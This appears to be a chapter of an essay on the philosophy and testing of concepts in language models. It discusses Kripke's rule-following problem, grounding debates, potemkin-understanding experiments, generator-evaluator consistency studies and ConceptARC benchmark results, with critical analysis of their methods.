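Kripke argued for a stronger conclusion through an imagined sceptic, who claims that nothing about the girl, including everything in her mind, makes it true that she meant plus. If she says she meant that you count two heaps together, the sceptic asks how she knows that by "count" she didn't mean something that changes for large heaps. If she appeals to what she would have answered, the sceptic points out that she would make mistakes with long numbers and would die before finishing the longest ones. Philosophers still disagree about whether this shows anything about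 meaning. A tester only has to deal with the simpler point that any finite set of answers fits more than one rule.

A finite test is informative only if the tester has some reason to think the answerer is following one of a limited set of rules. For example, suppose a teacher knows that a pupil either adds correctly, forgets to carry, or writes down every column's total in full. Asking for 21 + 14 won't show which method he uses, because all three give 35. Asking for 27 + 15 is enough to tell, because the answer will be 42 if he adds correctly, 32 if he forgets to carry, and 312 if he writes the 12 in full next to the 3.

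The answers alone can't justify limiting the rules, because they fit all the others too. The teacher's justification comes from years of marking. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly assumes that people in general could misunderstand a concept in a vast number of ways, but that only a limited number occur in practice. Nobody has comparable experience with a new language model, and a rule like quus is less far-fetched for a model than for a child. Small models trained on short sums often go wrong on longer ones. A tester could instead assume that the model follows the simplest rule that fits its answers, but what is simple for a person may not be simple for a model. If the same 3,249 sums kept appearing in its training data, memorising them could be easier for it than learning to add.

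### Having part of a concept

As stated here, all four accounts treat having a concept as all or nothing. In his essay on explicitness, Benson-Tilsen (2023) proposed instead that a mind possesses an idea to the extent that it can do the tasks that the idea makes possible in some mind.

This fits many of the examples better than a yes-or-no answer does. Putnam could order an elm table, work out that an elm has roots and ask a forester which tree was which, but he couldn't pick out an elm himself. Mary could use "and" to describe a room but not to reason about it. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had less of the concept of Pollard's rho while the algorithm's name was blocked. Nobody has to decide how much is enough, and the four accounts seem to differ over which tasks matter most.

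But the proposal makes it hard to say how much of an idea someone has. A shopkeeper who follows a version of quus that changes at a trillion would get every sum she meets in her shop right, but nearly all of the infinitely many others wrong. She has nearly all of addition if you weight the tasks by how often they come up, and almost none if you count them equally. The phrase "in some mind" adds another difficulty, because it includes minds that don't exist yet. Mathematicians are still finding new uses for the axiom of choice, so nobody can list all the tasks it makes possible.

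Different ideas can also make the same things possible. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, and compares it to rewriting a function in a program with different basic parts. A model that can derive breadth-first search by simplifying Dijkstra's algorithm can do what breadth-first search makes possible. By his definition, it would possess the idea even if it had never encountered it. That definition is reasonable for predicting what the model can do, but less so for judging whether it has formed a new concept.

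### Whether language models have concepts

A modern language model can define "elm" much better than Putnam could. People disagree about whether a system that learns from text can know what the words are about. Few on either side think that a good definition settles this, because the model could have copied it.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument against this in 2020. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains, they define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A model trained only on form never encounters anything outside language, so they conclude that it can't learn meaning.

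In their main example, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to reply in place of one of the islanders. It gets through small talk easily. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who grabs some sticks and asks for help. The octopus can't suggest anything useful, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

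The bear example is now a poor test of language models, because they have read a great deal about bears and sticks and can give sensible advice. But Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on the octopus failing. They could say that an octopus tapping a million cables would give better replies and still not know what a stick is.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that this is the wrong requirement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. The argument is strong for concepts of things nobody has seen, such as justice, prime numbers and quarks. A model that reliably identifies prime numbers, proves things about them and finds mistakes in others' proofs has about as much contact with prime numbers as a mathematician does.

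The argument is weaker for colours. Text shows that orange is between red and yellow, but someone who knew only such relations wouldn't know what orange looks like. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea considers whether a model could use learned similarities between colours to run something like a simulation. He also suggests that many features of human conceptual thinking could be important without being necessary for having a concept. If so, a blind person can have the concept of orange, and perhaps a model can too.

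Twin Earth is a harder case for Piantadosi and Hill. In 1750, writers on the two planets could have written exactly the same books. A model trained on either set would have the same numbers, although one set was about water and the other about XYZ. So relations between words can't determine what the words are about. But Putnam also supposed that a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth had the same thoughts and feelings. If those didn't determine what the man was talking about, it is unfair to demand that a model's numbers determine what its words are about.

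Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen therefore look outside the model. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), they argue that a word refers to something because of the causal history linking a community's use of the word to that thing. A false belief doesn't prevent this, as in Kripke's Gödel example. They imagine Luke, who has come across only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence is false, but Luke can still use the name to refer to Peano. They argue that a model trained on a community's writing may be able to refer in the same way. If so, the model trained on Earth's books would be writing about water.

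But as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, Putnam also required speakers to have certain intentions, such as intending to refer to the same kind of stuff as everyone else, and it is controversial whether a model could have them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that literal meaning requires intentions that models can't plausibly have. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) rejects this requirement, even for people, and holds that chatbots' language is meaningful whether or not they are agents or members of the community.

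Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer, referring to something takes little understanding of it. Luke can refer to Peano and still fail any test about him. A road sign that says "Bend ahead" is meaningful, but it has no concept of a bend. If the community account gives a model concepts, it requires so little of the model that a tester learns almost nothing about what the model can do with them.

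The account also has an odd consequence, which *Technohybridism* (2026) raises. If a word's meaning depends partly on how a community uses it, models can change that meaning once people read and repeat what the models write. People who now ask a forester which tree is an elm may start to ask a chatbot. The chatbot would then have the role Putnam gave to experts, and its mistaken uses of "elm" might eventually become correct.

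Critics can draw a different argument from Brandom's view. *Asymmetric Communication* holds that models only generate possible moves in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, while people decide what standing those moves have. A model that asserts something today and denies it tomorrow doesn't lose anyone's trust the way a colleague would, or have to make amends. This is a good reason to doubt that models make assertions in the full sense, but a weaker reason to doubt that they have concepts, since a castaway with nobody to answer to can still work out that the clouds mean rain.

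Bender and Koller's argument was about systems that learn only from text, but many leading models now also train on images, use software tools, and go through further training that rewards good answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this further training can connect a model with the world. If developers reward a model for true answers about elms, some of its internal states acquire the function of tracking elms, much as natural selection gave a frog's eye the function of detecting flies. They think the same can happen in limited areas even when a model only learns to predict text. This is the most promising reply to Bender and Koller, but it works only to the extent that the rewards depend on the truth. Raters who can't tell an elm from a beech may reward whichever answer sounds better.

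Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, combines most of these replies. He notes that people disagree about whether models have meaning through inference or through reference, and whether causes inside or outside the model provide the reference. He finds sixteen possible positions and has seen people defend five of them. He defends a sixth, that both basic language models and chatbots have meaning through both inference and reference, and that causes both inside and outside the model provide the reference. But researchers still disagree. In a 2022 survey, about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

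Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that researchers should settle the matter by studying the models' internal workings. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews such work and concludes that models differ profoundly from people but do more than count which words occur together. It argues that some of their internal structures are comparable to forms of human understanding.

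Looking inside a model could also help with Kripke's problem, because a tester who knew how the model adds would know which rules it might be following. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that the models it examined used a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single general method. These heuristics are rules of thumb that each work for some sums and together usually give the right answer. A teacher's list of common mistakes would be little help in choosing questions for such a model.

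## Tests that start from a definition

A teacher who knows the usual mistakes in addition can find out how a pupil adds from one well-chosen sum, and most exams rely on the same kind of knowledge. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa, Bec Weeks and Sendhil Mullainathan formally state what such an exam assumes and test whether the assumption holds for language models. They start with all the strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible examples and definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function, f, that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). They assume that exactly one interpretation is correct and call it f∗. F_h is the set of interpretations people might have, which contains f∗ and the mistaken versions that occur in practice. F_l is the set of interpretations language models might have.

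A keystone set is a minimal set of strings that separates f∗ from every mistaken interpretation in F_h. If a person marks them all correctly, her interpretation must be f∗. The set can be very small because people's mistakes tend to be systematic. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

The main result is that a keystone set is a valid test for models if F_l is the same as F_h. This is slightly stricter than necessary. It is enough for everything in F_l to be in F_h, because the test would still work if models made only some of the mistakes that people make. But if a model can have an interpretation that no person has, that interpretation might agree with f∗ on the whole keystone set and differ from it elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that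 Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

### A keystone set for leap years

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Suppose people misunderstand this rule in only three ways, and there are only five years to ask about.

| Interpretation | 1900 | 2000 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
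| Correct rule | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Every year that divides by 4 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Years that divide by 4, but never those that divide by 100 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Every even year | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A language model | no | yes | no | no | no |

The keystone set is 1900 and 2000. Asking about 1900 exposes the first and third mistakes, and asking about 2000 exposes the second. Asking about 2024 doesn't help, because people who make any of the three mistakes still get it right.

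The model in the last row was trained on many explanations that use 1900 and 2000 as the tricky cases, so it classifies those two years correctly but has no rule for the rest. It passes the test and then classifies 2024 as not a leap year, which no person in this example could do.

Adding 2024 to the test would catch this model but not one that was wrong about 2022 or 2023, much as a longer list of sums doesn't rule out every version of quus.

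### Defining 32 concepts and using them

The researchers used definitions as their keystone because we normally assume that someone who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. They chose 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as analogy and the Shakespearean sonnet. Nine came from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, which means that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The other eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what you have already spent on it.

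The researchers tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the 224 definitions correct. If a model defined a concept correctly, they gave it three kinds of task on that concept. In classification, the model decided whether an example fitted the concept. In generation, it wrote an example under extra conditions, such as a passage about gratitude that used the word "gravity" but no adjectives. In editing, it changed an example to make it fit or not fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

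The models failed 40 per cent of the generation tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 27.5 per cent of the examples, which the researchers report as 0.55 because they doubled the rate so that random guessing would score 1. The table averages the seven models' failure rates in each field, using the undoubled rates for classification.

| Field | Classification | Generation | Editing |
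|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In the researchers' best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to fill in the missing last word of the third line of a four-line poem. The first line ended in "out", and the missing word had to describe where or how a lonely cat was sitting. "About" would have worked, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", GPT-4o correctly said no.

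The 71 per cent figure for game theory is less clear. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so Gemini and Qwen2-VL, which failed every time, had at most nine failures each. The conditions were also fiddly. For Pareto optimality, a model had to fill in a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without using any number twice. A model could fail by getting the numbers wrong even if it understood the concept.

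One correct definition may also be too little evidence that a model understands a concept. The researchers accept that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. So they ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass. They then checked whether it got ten further examples right, and the longer test was only modestly better at predicting this. But ten in a row is a demanding standard. A model that classifies 95 per cent of examples correctly would meet it only about 60 per cent of the time if its mistakes were independent.

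### Models that mark their own answers

A model could fail these tasks because it has a wrong but consistent idea of the concept, or because it applies the concept inconsistently. To find out which, the researchers asked nine models, including OpenAI's newer o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether its own examples fitted the concept. The models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so 32 per cent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 per cent.

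The researchers then built a test that needs no human marker after the first step. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. If the model gets the question right, it writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then marks the answers, and each mark that differs from the expected one counts as a failure.

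For example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a new question about two people at a family reunion. The grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

The researchers argue that this procedure gives a lower bound on potemkins. If the model rejects an answer that is wrong, it misunderstood the concept when it answered. If it rejects a right answer, as Claude did, it misunderstood the concept when it marked. If it accepts its own wrong answer, the test misses the misunderstanding. They report a rate of 0.62, again doubled. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, undoes the doubling, which gives 23 per cent for GPT-4o and an average of 31 per cent across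 the models.

Even 31 per cent may not be a lower bound, because it counts every slip as a misunderstanding. The instructions told the marker to accept an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct, so a fussy marker could reject a good answer for skipping a step. A model asked to make an answer wrong might also fail to do so, and then rightly mark the answer correct. That would count as a failure too, but might only show that the model is bad at planting errors.

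### When more than one interpretation is acceptable

The most serious objection is that many concepts have no f∗. The researchers describe a concept as a set of rules for sorting things, which works well for a haiku (though many English-language haiku poets ignore the syllable count). It works badly for "species". Polar bears and brown bears sometimes have fertile young together, so they are one species if species are defined strictly by interbreeding, but two if they are defined by ancestry or way of life. It works even worse for "justice". People disagree about whether fair pay depends on effort, need or results, and a dictionary won't show that any of them is wrong. Even for "penguin", people have many versions of the concept.

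Most of the framework still works if we replace f∗ with a set of acceptable interpretations. A person now passes a test if at least one acceptable interpretation fits all her answers, and a keystone set is one that nobody with an unacceptable interpretation can pass. As before, passing a keystone set guarantees that a model's interpretation is acceptable if the only unacceptable interpretations it might have are ones that people have too.

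Russia kept the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, until 1918, so Russians had a 29 February in 1900. If we accept both calendars, "every year that divides by 4" is no longer a mistake, and 1900 no longer has a single right answer. The keystone set becomes 2000 and 2022, which expose the two remaining mistakes. The model in the table also passes this test, but it is still wrong about 2024, which is a leap year in both calendars.

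So a model can have potemkin understanding of a concept that has no single correct interpretation, but a tester has fewer chances to detect it. An answer shows a misunderstanding only if no acceptable interpretation is consistent with both that answer and the model's earlier ones.

This weakens the results for psychological biases most. The examples for classification were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a particular bias, and their majority view was used as the right answer. One of the biases was naive cynicism, which is assuming that other people are more selfish than they are. If two psychologists saw it in a post and the third didn't, a model that agreed with the third was marked wrong. The models classified examples least accurately in this field, where the right answers are most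 open to dispute, but long personal stories may also be harder to judge.

The objection barely weakens the game theory results, because the terms have exact definitions and the models still misclassified 21 per cent of the examples. It doesn't explain away GPT-4o's poem either. A tolerant poet might accept "out" and "soft" as a loose rhyme because both end in a "t", but GPT-4o's own answer was that they don't rhyme, so no interpretation of rhyme fits both the poem and that answer.

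Contradictions of this kind are hard to interpret when the concept is "justice". A tester wouldn't need to know which answer was right to spot one, but people's views about justice are full of exceptions, so an apparent contradiction may be a distinction she hasn't thought of. Asking only about clear cases, such as punishing someone known to be innocent, wouldn't solve the problem, because many bad interpretations of justice also lead to the right answers there. A definition wouldn't be much use as a keystone even for people, since a student can summarise a famous theory of justice perfectly and still be bad at noticing when someone has been treated unfairly.

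### People who misapply their own rules

People also misapply rules they can state. Some adults, for example, can define a triangle but deny that a lopsided one is a triangle. If this is common, a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in people too, and the models' failures look less strange.

The researchers answer this with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, such as rhyming "out" with "soft". The examples are convincing, but the researchers chose them for that purpose and didn't give the same tasks to people who had just defined the concepts correctly. We therefore don't know how often people would fail, which could be quite often for some tasks. Many people who can define iambic pentameter can't write a line of it, and an economics student who can define a mixed-strategy equilibrium might struggle to invent a game whose equilibrium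 has particular probabilities.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) compares people and models more carefully. In people, the abilities to do a task, explain it and find mistakes in it go together, though imperfectly, so a good explanation is reasonable evidence that someone can do the task. In models the connection is weaker. This seems right, but it makes the difference a matter of degree, and measuring it requires testing people as well.

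Other evidence suggests that the connection really can be very weak in models. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on a problem in which rival sellers choose where to set up in a market. In the ordinary version of the task, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30 per cent of the time and never carried one out. The newer GPT-5-mini described one 37 per cent of the time and carried one out 18.5 per cent of the time. With different instructions, both of GPT-5-mini's rates were 25.9 per cent, which the study treats as closing the gap. But the study's figures seem to show that the model still described a correct strategy without following it in about 15 per cent of cases. The rates were equal partly because in other cases it acted correctly without having described a correct strategy.

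*Agentic Large Language Models* groups the potemkin results with another failure, in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. It describes models' understanding in use as "real but uneven". The same description fits most students, so a human comparison group would be very useful.

### Newer models

All seven models in the main experiment are now several generations old. Only one, DeepSeek-R1, was a reasoning model. It made the fewest mistakes in classification (23.5 per cent) but tied with Qwen2-VL for the most in editing (52 per cent). Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from late 2026, so the failure rates may well be out of date.

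*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 491 concepts. They used twelve tests to measure generator-evaluator consistency, which is how often a model that has produced something with a given property later agrees that it has that property. In one test, the model writes an example of a concept and then judges whether the example fits the concept. In another, it gives a right answer with deliberately wrong reasoning and then judges whether the reasoning is wrong.

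The models generated the concepts from questions in an existing benchmark. For each question, the model had to decide whether answering it depended on a concept and, if so, name the concept in at most three words. The prompt describes a concept as a "compressible rule/definition system" for producing or recognising many instances from a few principles, and gives Bayes' rule, opportunity cost and the haiku as examples. It excludes plain facts, opinions, particular people, historical events such as the Industrial Revolution, and "complex mechanisms that resist clean summarization".

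That last exclusion removes many of the concepts that Benson-Tilsen called smeared out. It is sensible for an automatic test, because a model can't easily check an example against a concept that nobody can summarise, but it means the study can't show whether models are consistent about such concepts. The exclusion is also loose, since the prompt lists "longevity" and "vaccines" as concepts, and the few principles behind longevity would be hard to write down.

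The table gives average scores for six of the tests, corrected so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the model produced and then judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| An example with a list of features, at least one of them false | 0.91 |
| An example of the concept | 0.89 |
| A non-example of the concept | 0.67 |
| A list of examples | 0.60 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 0.58 |
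| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | −0.08 |

The newer models therefore usually recognised their own examples, but they did no better than chance at recognising their own incomplete reasoning, perhaps because it is often debatable whether an explanation leaves out something essential. They also had trouble with a test in which a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that all the original options are wrong, adds "none of the above", and then answers the new question. In a small sample, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" only about 30 per cent of the time. Some of these failures may have come from rewrites that left one of the original options right, in which case the model was right to choose it.

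Ten of the twelve tests end with a yes-or-no question, and the consistent answer is always "yes". The model has to agree that its example is an example, that its non-example is a non-example and that its bad reasoning is bad. A model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score on all ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to agree. The earlier study dealt with this better, by having models mark wrong answers as well as right ones.

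A model can also be consistent and wrong. Someone who thinks that every even year is a leap year can apply this rule without ever contradicting himself. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. Within a single model, though, being more consistent about a concept didn't predict more mistakes about it. With so few models, something else about them could easily explain the pattern, so it is weak evidence that consistency is harmful, but it is still a good reason not to treat consistency as a sign of understanding.

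### Whether a test measures what it is named after

Psychologists and social scientists have long asked whether a test measures what it claims to measure, which they call its validity. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) applied this question to coreference tests, one of the oldest ways to test whether a computer understands language. Coreference is when two expressions refer to the same thing, like "Robert" and "he" in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". A system that can't tell who "he" is hasn't understood the sentence, so researchers have used coreference to test understanding since the 1960s.

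People who build coreference tests disagree about what coreference is. One well-known collection of texts marks it only for a few categories, such as people, organisations and places. Another marks it for almost any noun phrase and even for some verbs. Porada compared seven collections and found that differences in systems' scores often coincided with differences in how the collections defined coreference. A system could therefore appear to generalise badly because the definition had changed. The same could happen with any test of "justice" or "species" whose author had picked one definition.

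Another check is convergent validity, or whether different tests of the same thing agree. Porada found that coreference tests can rank systems differently, and that improvements on one style of test didn't always carry over to another.

The two self-marking exercises in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* have this problem. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o contradicted themselves more than any other model in the first exercise, at 31 and 32 per cent, but had two of the three lowest failure rates in the second, at 18 and 23 per cent. The rate for o3-mini was less than 2 per cent in the first and 33 per cent in the second. The exercises used different concepts, which may explain part of the difference. But if both measured how well a model grasps concepts in general, they should have ranked the models in roughly the same order.

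A test can also measure something other than what it is meant to. The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011, uses pairs of sentences in which one word changes what a pronoun refers to. If a tree crashes through my roof and I have to get it removed, "it" is the tree, but if I have to get it repaired, "it" is the roof. The idea was that only a system with common sense could answer correctly. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that when researchers gave a language model called RoBERTa versions of the sentences that made no sense, it still chose the expected answer at least 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. It must have been using clues such as the fact that people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees.

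That shortcut made a model look better than it was, but the extra conditions in the potemkin experiment could do the opposite. A model that understands Pareto optimality could fail because it repeated a number. A tester could check this by asking the same model for tables that meet equally fiddly conditions but don't involve game theory. If it fails those just as often, its failures in the potemkin experiment are poor evidence about whether it understands Pareto optimality.

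## Tests that sample a concept's many uses

A tester can find out whether a model has a concept without first defining it, by sampling many of the concept's uses and seeing how many the model manages. Benson-Tilsen suggested something like this in 2023, when the reader asked him what a language model would have to do to change his mind. He answered that it would have to understand things deeply, and he gave three signs of this: finding new instances of an idea and new analogies for it, reshaping the idea when told that certain statements about it must hold, and working out what new evidence implies.

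Someone who understands angular momentum, for example, might recognise it in a collapsing star, which spins faster as it shrinks, like the skater. Told that light has angular momentum but no mass, she would see that momentum can't always be mass times velocity. And if she learned that the earth's days were getting longer, she would ask what was gaining the turning that the earth was losing. (It is mostly the moon, whose orbit is slowly widening.)

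Benson-Tilsen found it frustrating to turn these signs into a pass mark. He expected that people would show him a model making an analogy, or inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A", and that he wouldn't care. He was interested in whatever produces such behaviour in people, which he called understanding and admitted he couldn't define. A single analogy is weak evidence of it, since the analogy may be in the model's training data. A hundred analogies in subjects the tester picked at random would be better evidence, though Benson-Tilsen never said how many would be enough.

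His two examples of concepts differ in how quickly a tester runs out of questions. A model that has learned "red and smaller than a microwave" from two lists can sort a new item and infer that anything on the first list is red. A tester can ask little else, because the concept is two familiar ideas joined by "and". A simple program could find it by trying every pair from a list of properties, which for 200 properties is only 19,900 pairs. Angular momentum has a short formula too, but people were still finding new uses for it centuries after Newton, so a tester could keep asking about it for much longer.

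### One concept in many puzzles

In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) tested sixteen simple spatial concepts by varying each one over ten puzzles. The format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each ConceptARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to three new grids, which makes 480 new grids in total.

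In one puzzle about sameness, the rule keeps only objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps only lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the rule copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half otherwise. People can write and mark these puzzles without defining sameness. A solver who had learned only "same shape" would fail the second and third.

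People got 91 per cent of the grids right on average, with three guesses at each. GPT-4 got 19 per cent, and the program that had won a 2020 ARC contest got 51 per cent. That program searched for combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, so a middling score doesn't require much grasp of sameness. The human score is also a little inflated, because the researchers designed the puzzles to be easy for people and excluded 67 of their 482 participants for failing the simplest ones or giving useless explanations.

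By 2025, some models did about as well as people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the puzzles as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. OpenAI's o3 got 77 per cent of the grids right with one guess, compared with 73 per cent for people on their first guess.

The researchers also asked each model to state its rule, and checked whether it was the one the puzzle's designers had intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the numbers that appeared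 least often and chose the second smallest of them, which happened to be right.

When the models could also run code, about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The true gap could be smaller, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26 per cent. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't be misled by numbers standing for colours.

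With pictures instead of numbers, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Gemini stated the intended rule for 24 per cent of the grids but produced only 6 per cent of them correctly. Counting correct grids therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with numbers and understated it with pictures. Their rules also varied between attempts. When each model tried 48 grids three times, its rule fell into the same class all three times for only a little over half of them.

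### Newer models and newer puzzles

The ConceptARC puzzles have been online since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that makes new ones. It combines a scene, a way of selecting objects in the scene, and a change to make to those objects. "Turn everything inside the rectangle green" becomes a puzzle about above and below if the program selects the objects above the rectangle instead. The researchers made 1,600 puzzles for the same sixteen concepts, with ten new grids each, and tested eight reasoning models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right.

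| Concept | People, original puzzles | GPT-4, original puzzles | Qwen3.5-27B, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 94% | 33% | 83% |
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 7% | 81% |
| Inside and outside | 91% | 10% | 58% |
| Order | 83% | 27% | 40% |
| Same and different | 88% | 17% | 36% |
| Count | 88% | 13% | 33% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the puzzles differ and people and GPT-4 had three guesses. The eight models averaged 54 per cent on the original puzzles and 31 per cent on the new ones. They may have memorised some of the originals, but the new puzzles may also be harder. The new counting puzzles, for instance, show the answer as coloured stripes laid over the grid, whereas the originals usually used a separate bar.

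Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. That is a strict standard, since a solver with an independent 90 per cent chance on each grid would solve all ten in only 35 per cent of puzzles. But the model also seems to have been reliable with some rules and poor with others. If it had had the same independent 63 per cent chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1 per cent of the puzzles.

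A model can also solve a puzzle reliably without having a concept that covers many puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues trained a tiny network from scratch on 24 examples of each puzzle. It then solved all ten new grids in 58 per cent of the puzzles, far more than any of the large models did. But it learned a separate code for each puzzle, so it would have had no code for a new puzzle about sameness.

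The researchers also looked inside Qwen3.5-27B. They measured how often two puzzles with the same label had more similar internal representations than two with different labels, where chance would give 50 per cent. At the layer where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73 per cent for puzzles that called for the same change, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64 per cent for puzzles about the same concept. A person sorting the puzzles might also group all the recolouring ones together, so this result doesn't show that the model lacks a concept of inside and outside.

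*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) instead tested several uses of a single rule. Its name refers to potemkin understanding. For each of 400 ARC puzzles, a model had to write a program that carries out the puzzle's rule, say which of five before-and-after pairs follow it, make a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before". The five models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and most had little time to reason.

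The models passed all five tasks on 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores. Part of the drop occurs because five tasks give a model five chances to fail. So the researchers compared two ways of asking five questions about 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks. Asking about each of the five uses once exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, while asking about one use five times did so in 20.2 per cent. The difference is modest and the sample small, but the result favours testing a wide range of uses. On 50 puzzles that the researchers wrote themselves, no model passed all five tasks more than 8 per cent of the time.

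The examples in an ARC puzzle often fit more than one rule, so a model could fail by following a reasonable rule that the tester hadn't chosen. This probably explains only a minority of failures. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its wrong answer matched its own program only 21 per cent of the time. The model usually wasn't following any single rule throughout.

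### Typical furniture

A tester can also sample the things a concept covers. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares people's judgements about 1,049 items in 34 categories with the internal representations of more than 40 language models. The items come from the experiments of the 1970s, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. A model represents a word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings.

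The researchers first had a program sort the items into groups by their embeddings alone, and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. The researchers then measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, to see whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, but 0.38 for BERT, a small and fairly old model.

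Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the broad categories but miss much of their internal structure. The claim about broad categories is well supported, but the one about internal structure is less secure, because the distance between two embeddings is a crude measure of typicality and a model might give ratings much like people's if asked directly. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers couldn't test leading commercial models such as GPT-5. And a mismatch in typicality wouldn't show that a model had the wrong category, since people find some odd numbers more typical than others while knowing that all of them are odd.

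### Predicting orbits without gravity

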